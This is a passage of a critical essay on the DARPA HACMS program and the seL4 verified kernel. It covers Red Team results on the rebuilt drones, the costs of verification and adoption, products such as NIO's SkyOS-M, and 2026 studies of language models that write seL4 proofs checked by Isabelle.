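Cofer and colleagues quote the Red Team's conclusion that the final vehicles were "resilient against most forms of attack", to a degree rarely seen even in hardened systems already in use. In the same quotation, the team says it found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the formally verified components it assessed in the final phase. Cofer and colleagues add that the team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft.

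Draper Laboratory's report contains the same praise, but it also explains why the team wrote "most". Vulnerabilities remained in three areas.

The first was specification. On one aircraft, which the report does not name, the team found a way to violate the geofence because the specification did not match what people would expect a geofence to do. A ground vehicle in the same program could crash into obstacles because its developers had modelled its braking poorly. A proof cannot catch such errors in a specification. Fisher and colleagues say that the ULB's geofencing software was proved functionally correct. If the ULB was the aircraft the team attacked, the violation does not contradict that proof.

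Communications security was worse: for nearly every critical weakness the team had found in the original vehicles' communications, it found a corresponding critical vulnerability in the final ones. Draper Laboratory does not count this against the HACMS tools, because nobody had claimed that they provided proven cryptographic protection. But the finding matters for the article's argument, because Klein and coauthors assume strong and correctly implemented cryptography when they argue that only authenticated commands reach the flight computer. The public report does not describe the vulnerabilities or the vehicles that had them, so readers cannot tell whether an attacker could have used them to give commands or only to disrupt the link.

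The last area was misuse of the tools. Developers without expert knowledge did not always understand what each tool had verified, so they could believe they had more protection than they did. This also affects the third premise, because the method is supposed to work for ordinary engineers.

The accounts also differ about the earlier phases. Fisher writes that the Red Team could not disrupt the rebuilt vehicles in any test after the first. Draper Laboratory says that the intermediate assessments and regular cooperation with the developers uncovered many more vulnerabilities, which the developers then removed. Both statements can be true, since many vulnerabilities do not let an attacker disrupt a vehicle, and Draper's also covers the ground vehicles. But the final systems owed some of their security to a cycle of attack and repair, which Cofer and colleagues call "patch and pray" and had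 wanted to replace with software secure from the start.

In public, the developers sometimes claimed more than the evidence supported. According to McKenna, Cofer said the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". The abstract of the developers' final report, *Secure mathematically-assured composition of control models* (2017) by Cofer, Backes and colleagues, describes tools for building software that is provably secure against "many classes of cyber-attack". This narrower claim fits the Red Team's findings much better.

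### The DEF CON challenge and DARPA's later account

On 6 August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and for the first time let anyone try to break in. Ray Richards of DARPA said nobody succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. Participants could do whatever they wanted to the camera software, including crashing its virtual machine, which the ground station could restart remotely. Flight-safety rules prevented the quadcopter from flying during the challenge.

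The challenge usefully brought in new attackers, but it was otherwise a weaker test than those of 2015 and 2017. The published accounts do not say how many people took part, how long they tried or how much they knew about the system. A convention also leaves much less time than the six weeks that the Red Team had with full documentation. Gernot Heiser (2021) therefore gave the event too much weight when he wrote on the seL4 mailing list, a week after the event, that seL4's verified security enforcement had "comprehensively" defeated the hackers.

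DARPA's case study is more dramatic than the earlier publications. Klein and coauthors and Cofer and colleagues both describe a single safety pilot, who, according to Klein and coauthors, never touched the controls. DARPA describes "two test pilots at the controls" and says the team was willing to risk both their lives. The ULB has room for two people, so the accounts may describe different flights, or the earlier ones may leave out a second person, but the published record does not settle the question.

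DARPA's case study and Fisher and colleagues also differ on the order of events. In the case study, the developers rewrite about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, divide its mission computer into partitions and then hand it over to the Red Team. Fisher and colleagues place the rewriting in Phase 1 and the partitions in Phase 2, with an attack period after each. By merging the two phases, DARPA makes the Phase 1 success look like evidence for isolation, although the Phase 1 quadcopter had no separate mission computer and no seL4.

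DARPA also says that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". This can be true if a successful hack means taking control of a rebuilt aircraft, but readers could wrongly conclude that the Red Team found nothing. Draper Laboratory reports a geofence violation and critical communications vulnerabilities.

### What failed attacks can show

The rebuilt vehicles were clearly much harder to attack than the originals. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from formal proof, because the developers combined authentication, partitions, memory-safe code and a verified kernel. None of the accounts describes an attack on a vehicle that ran the same partitions on an unverified kernel.

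Some comparisons are still possible, though the HACMS publications do not make them. In Phase 1, authentication and memory-safe code were enough to stop this team's radio attacks on the quadcopter. In the final demonstration, the attackers reached the unsecured quadcopter's encryption keys through its camera, so separating the camera made a difference. But a well-built kernel without a proof might have kept the camera separate too. To measure what the proof contributed, the Red Team would have had to attack two otherwise identical vehicles, one with seL4 and one with an unverified kernel that enforced the same boundaries.

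A failed attack also shows only that one team could not succeed in the time it had. Suppose a kernel contains a flaw that the team has a 30 percent chance of finding in one assessment. If two assessments are independent, the team will miss the flaw both times about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). But the same people did every assessment, so they could easily overlook the same kind of flaw again.

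The quadcopter's mission computer, for example, had a cache fault in its kernel during the tests. The Red Team had the source code, but the fault remained until the seL4 Foundation fixed it in 2026. An attacker in the camera's Linux system could not have triggered it, but the tests clearly did not show that the kernel was free of serious faults.

Klein and coauthors treat the attacks as only part of their case. They say the tests served to validate the strength of their security claims and to uncover missed assumptions, interface problems and other issues that the researchers had failed to recognise. Combining proofs with attacks is sensible, because a proof covers every possible input, which no attacker can try, while an attacker can look for places where the real vehicle differs from the model. The geofence violation and the misuse of the tools were therefore among the most useful results,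 since they revealed the kind of problem that a proof misses, but the article mentions neither.

The reply has a weakness that none of the HACMS accounts discusses. It is strongest where a proof already supports the claim being tested, but in 2018 the isolation theorems did not yet cover seL4 as a hypervisor, which is how both vehicles used it. The final quadcopter also used seL4 with real-time extensions, according to Fisher and colleagues, and the real-time version had no functional correctness proof until 2026. DARPA's statement that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition is therefore too strong. When the article appeared, the case that seL4 could contain a hostile Linux system depended partly on proofs about closely related versions of the kernel and partly on the Red Team's failure to break out of its partition.

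## Cost, adoption and how far the result carries

The third premise is that ordinary engineers can rebuild existing systems at an acceptable cost. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* goes further, concluding that some high-assurance systems now cost less to build with formal verification than with traditional testing. The article gives supporting figures for the kernel but none for the vehicles.

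### The price of the kernel proof

Designing and coding seL4, which has 8,700 lines of C, took 2 person-years, and the proofs specific to the kernel took another 18. Klein and coauthors compare this total of 20 with the 6 person-years spent on L4Ka::Pistachio, an unverified microkernel of similar size from the same family. The verified kernel therefore took about 3.3 times as much work. They also compare it with traditional certification at EAL7, the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products. Certification at that level would take more than 45.9 person-years for the same amount of code, or about 2.3 times the work that seL4 took.

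The figure of 45.9 person-years is an estimate from a cost model that Ed Colbert and Barry Boehm published in 2008, not the recorded effort of an actual certification. The comparison is also between two different things, a proof and a certificate. Klein and coauthors are right that the proof is stronger evidence about the code, but a customer who requires a certificate still has to pay for an evaluation.

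Fisher and colleagues count the effort differently. They give 2 person-years for design and code, 11 for the proof of functional correctness and 9 for research on the proof tools. Their comparison with other verified systems uses only the first two items, a total of 13. The article's 18 person-years also include later proofs, such as those about isolation. The choice of total changes both ratios:

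| Work included | Person-years | Compared with the unverified kernel (6) | EAL7 estimate (45.9) compared with this total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and functional correctness | 13 | 2.2 times | 3.5 times |
| Code and all seL4 proofs | 20 | 3.3 times | 2.3 times |
| Code, all seL4 proofs and tools | 29 | 4.8 times | 1.6 times |

The last row assumes that the 18 person-years exclude all work on tools. A team starting a similar kernel today could use the existing tools, so 20 is the better guide to its costs. The proof is cheaper than the EAL7 estimate in every row, but how much cheaper depends heavily on what is counted.

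The work also continues after the first proof. Andronick (2019), in *Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)*, describes the project's rule that if a change to verified code breaks a proof, the developers cannot merge the change until a team has repaired the proof. Heiser reports that the proof scripts have grown from 200,000 lines for the first proof to well over a million.

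These costs do not scale simply with the amount of code. According to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If n is that size, one large proof takes effort proportional to n². Dividing the software into k equal, independent modules would reduce this to

k × (n/k)² = n²/k,

so four modules would need a quarter of the effort. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than n. It also helps little with seL4, whose functions depend closely on each other. Fisher and colleagues make the same point with CompCert, a verified compiler that took only 3 person-years. A compiler works in separate passes, and each pass can have its own proof.

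### What reuse saves

Heiser thinks effort on the scale of seL4's proof is justified only for software that many systems can reuse. The kernel qualifies because a new vehicle needs no new kernel proof, and CAmkES generates the proofs about the system's configuration. Klein and coauthors therefore estimate that a suitable new system needs only person-weeks of proof effort, and that its developers can limit testing largely to the assumptions behind the proofs.

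The estimate is plausible, but the article names no system for which anyone measured those weeks. The estimate also covers only systems whose security follows from their architecture. The proof effort for the quadcopter was low partly because nobody proved its crypto component correct, and a customer who wanted that proof would have to pay for it separately.

Most of the cost of a retrofit probably comes from dividing up old software and rewriting parts of it. Neither the article nor Fisher and colleagues report what this work cost Boeing or what traditional testing would have cost. It is reasonable to expect the retrofit to be cheaper than traditional testing, but this can't be confirmed without both figures.

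The evidence on whether ordinary engineers can do this work is also mixed. Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding, which shows that the work does not require experts in formal verification, but they used methods, tools and components from the other HACMS partners. According to Heiser, most successful deployments in later projects came either from close collaboration with seL4's creators or from companies that hired several UNSW graduates, which suggests that such help matters.

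### Obstacles to adoption

In 2017, Fisher and colleagues already put expertise at the top of their list of obstacles. They cite a 2006 study's estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts worldwide. More universities had since begun to teach the subject, but many of the techniques still required a PhD.

Verified software also tends to be somewhat slower. In the standard test of message passing, seL4 took 227 processor cycles and a comparable unverified kernel took 206, a difference of about 10 percent. Code compiled with CompCert ran 12 percent slower than code compiled with the common compiler GCC at a normal optimisation setting. Developers make software faster by adding special code paths for common cases, and each path needs its own proof, so verification teams stop when the speed is good enough. The proof itself does not slow the software. For seL4 the loss of speed is a small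 obstacle, and Heiser regards the kernel as the benchmark for microkernel performance.

Time to market is a harder problem. Verification lengthens development, and many verified systems lack features that customers expect. Fisher and colleagues think full proofs will probably always be too expensive for products such as web entertainment unless regulators, courts or insurers demand them. Weaker methods can fit a normal schedule. Facebook's Infer, for example, checks a code change in under ten minutes, but it proves only that certain errors, such as null pointer exceptions, are absent.

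Whether a proof is worth its price also depends on what a flaw would cost, and software companies have rarely had to pay for the damage caused by flaws in their products. Andronick recalls that Tony Hoare, a pioneer of program proofs, expected expensive lawsuits to push companies towards verification. This did not happen, because a company could defend itself by showing that it had followed the state of the art, which did not include proofs.

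Regulators could change this, but the announcement of a panel at the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit describes a deadlock. Regulators will not require formal verification until the tools are mature and there are enough experts, companies will not invest in either without a market, and the market depends on regulators requiring verification.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act may help solve this problem. It sets security rules for digital products and applies in full from December 2027. Products that follow an official technical standard count as complying with the act. Andronick proposed adding formal verification to the draft standard for operating systems as a way to establish functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The drafters accepted all three additions. Under the earlier draft, the makers of a verified kernel would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such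 as a scan for memory errors. The standard was not yet final at the time of the summit.

### What seL4 itself leaves to its users

Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes". A company using it has to find or write a file system, network software and device drivers before its own application can run. Designing a fast and flexible system on seL4 takes expertise that Heiser describes as rare and slow to acquire, and this shortage has held back adoption.

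Heiser believes that new operating systems built on seL4, such as the commercial Kry10 OS and LionsOS, have now removed this barrier. LionsOS comes from Heiser's own group at UNSW and consists of small modules that developers can combine and replace. A second-year student wrote its driver for one Ethernet controller in 569 lines, while the Linux driver has 4,775. LionsOS can also run unmodified Linux drivers in virtual machines, though this is slower.

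This is good evidence that the work has become easier, though Heiser has an interest in the success of LionsOS. Martin Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist of the company behind Kry10 OS, was less satisfied in an abstract for the 2026 summit. Dehnel-Wild considers formal methods ready for products but blames their slow adoption on a history of overpromising, unpleasant tools that barely work together, and researchers who stay in the laboratory instead of supporting customers.

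### Studies and demonstrations

In the last phase of HACMS, the researchers examined whether their methods could help other military programs. Fisher and colleagues list studies of small ground robots, kits that make transport vehicles autonomous, control systems on ships, networked weapons and satellites. Each study produced a report on which HACMS technologies might be useful, and some also included a trial on part of the system. The studies show interest in a wide range of uses, but they don't show that these systems adopted seL4.

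According to Andronick, the HACMS partners rebuilt an autonomous US Army truck on seL4 and showed that it could resist attacks that the original was vulnerable to. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* mentions successful work on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, but not whether the military put any of them into regular service.

HACMS does not support DARPA's broad conclusion that its tools can prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities "across nearly all existing and future DoD systems". The retrofit limits the damage that vulnerabilities in old software can do, but does not remove them. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because it is easier to develop a program and its proof together. DARPA itself lists a steep learning curve, a shortage of trained users and less polished tools among the drawbacks.

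Some more recent work with seL4 is still at an early stage. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes how Collins Aerospace ran RapidEdge, its software for groups of drones, in a Linux virtual machine on seL4. Without changes, the software completed a simulated surveillance mission with several drones. The mission software ran on a real processor board, while other computers imitated the aircraft. RapidEdge normally needs several processor cores, and seL4's support for running a separate kernel on each core was unfinished, so the team ran one part of the software on seL4 and two others in the simulator.

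Cofer lists a smaller attack surface among the immediate security benefits. This is true at the boundary of the virtual machine, where seL4 controls what enters and leaves. But inside the virtual machine, all the mission software on the board still shares one Linux system. The ULB's mission software did too after the first step of its retrofit, and that step added no security by itself. Most of the benefit should come from the firewall, network guard and behaviour monitor that Collins planned to add next.

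Other projects presented at the 2026 summit were at a similar stage. DornerWorks prepared a demonstration of seL4 on the Throwbot 3, a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers and police can throw into a building. Trusted Science and Technology had built proofs of concept for Army ground vehicle software.

ABB, which makes control equipment for power and transport systems, evaluated seL4 partly to cut costs. It wants to update less critical software without recertifying the safety functions. If regulators accept that isolation makes recertification unnecessary, ABB would save money on every update, whereas the article covers only the cost of building a system.

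### Products

Some systems have gone beyond demonstration. *seL4 in Australia* (Heiser, Klein and Andronick, 2020) reports that a secure communication device based on seL4 had passed a security evaluation and been approved for defence use up to the level "secret". A second military device, which connects networks of different classifications, was still under evaluation. Heiser's 2026 account adds unnamed national security systems and SureVoice, a system made by the company MEP for communication between aircraft and the ground.

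The largest known civilian use of seL4 is in cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO. Qu (2024), in *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles*, reports that NIO had deployed its SkyOS software in more than 600,000 vehicles by October 2024. But only one member of the SkyOS family, SkyOS-M, uses seL4. It entered mass production in September 2024 with the ONVO L60, while other members had been in NIO's cars since 2022, so nearly all of the 600,000 vehicles must have run SkyOS without seL4. Heiser says NIO has since extended the seL4-based system to updated versions of other models, but gives no number.

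NIO's experience also indicates that once the kernel proof exists, the money goes into building the rest of the operating system. The company started this work in 2021 with two or three people and a prototype, and by 2024 the team had grown to about 40. They had to write services for processes, devices, files and networking, support part of the standard POSIX programming interface and build development tools. Qu gives no total, but a team of this size must have spent tens of person-years, possibly more than the 20 that seL4 and its proofs took. Even then, SkyOS-M controlled only vehicle body functions, and the safety certification of its core services was still only planned. Qu calls the shortage of developers with microkernel experience a continuing challenge.

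None of these accounts says whether the products use a verified configuration. If the 2024 ONVO L60 runs seL4 on a 64-bit Arm processor, it went on sale before the integrity proof for that architecture was complete. The proofs also don't cover systems that run one seL4 kernel across several cores. These products therefore show that companies find seL4 useful and fast enough to use in products they sell, but not that their customers receive the full guarantees described in the article.

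### Proofs written by AI

Most of seL4's 20 person-years went into proofs, so software that could write them might considerably change the economics of verification. Two groups tested this in 2026 by asking language models to re-prove theorems from the seL4 project. In both tests, the project's proof checker, Isabelle, checked the proofs, so a model's mistake could waste time but could not make a false theorem pass.

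Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on seL4 proofs and explanations of each step. They then tested it on 660 other theorems from all ten categories of seL4 proof. The model wrote complete proofs without feedback from Isabelle as it worked. It proved 341 theorems (51.67 percent) with up to 256 attempts at each, and 37 percent with only five.

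Along with each theorem, the model received the definitions and earlier lemmas that the human proof had used. Finding these is a large part of the work in a project with about 20,000 theorems and lemmas. On a subset of 105 theorems, the model proved 54 percent with this help and 23 percent without it. Its successful proofs were short, averaging about two steps each (670 steps for 341 theorems). In the category that connects the specification to the C code, it proved only 13 of 46 theorems.

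He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, let a model of similar size work with Isabelle step by step:

1. The model proposes many possible next steps, and Isabelle tries each one.
2. A program attempts to repair rejected steps, for example by replacing a lemma that does not exist with one that has a similar name.
3. Other tools discard duplicates and any goal for which they find a counterexample.
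4. The search continues from the most promising goals. If it fails, Isabelle's existing automatic prover, Sledgehammer, tries to finish the proof.

This method proved 77.6 percent of the theorems in its seL4 benchmark, compared with 40.3 percent for Sledgehammer alone. It proved 69.8 percent of the theorems from parts of the project that the model had not seen in training. The two groups used different theorems and gave their models different help, so the results do not show how much better one method is than the other.

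The success rate overstates the labour saved, because a one-line lemma counts as much as a long proof. The theorems that the system solved account for only 36.2 percent of the lines of human proof in the benchmark. It solved about 20 percent of the theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines.

He and colleagues also report that their system reduces the effort of writing proofs by 79.8 percent if experts write the beginning of the proofs it cannot complete alone. But this measure again gives every theorem equal weight. Theorems that the system proves without help account for 77.6 of those percentage points, so completing proofs that experts began adds only about 2.

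As a rough estimate, if effort were proportional to proof lines, automating 36.2 percent of the 18 person-years would save about 6.5. The verified kernel would then take 13.5 person-years, or 2.25 times as much effort as the unverified one instead of 3.3 times. The real saving could be smaller, since long proofs probably take more time per line, or much larger with better models. Both groups chose small models because they are cheap to run, and He and colleagues suggest letting a more capable one plan the long proofs.

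These tests leave out much of the work of verifying new software. The models received theorems that people had already stated correctly and knew to be provable. People had also divided the main result into thousands of manageable lemmas and built special proof methods for them. In a new project, someone must decide what the software should do, write that down precisely, find the conditions that always hold while it runs, and change the code when a proof reveals a fault. The checker cannot detect a specification that fails to express what its users want, as the Red Team's geofence violation showed.

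The tests are closer to maintaining existing proofs than to verifying a new system. When a small change to the kernel breaks a proof, the theorem often needs little or no change, and many related proofs are available as examples. AI could therefore reduce the cost of maintaining seL4 before it reduces the cost of verifying entirely new systems.

Some developers already use AI for more than proofs. In another abstract for the 2026 summit, John Hatcliff of Kansas State University describes AI agents that write models, component contracts, code and tests for seL4 systems and then run the verification tools. People still take part in the design, check the stated properties and audit the results. The work is part of the same DARPA-funded project as Collins Aerospace's drone software. The abstract gives no figures for time or cost.

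AI also affects the risk of leaving software unverified. Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a family of programming languages, wrote for the same summit that AI code analysis was a nuisance in early 2025 but was finding critical vulnerabilities in early 2026. If attackers can find flaws more easily, a proof that rules out whole classes of them is worth more, even if it costs the same to produce.
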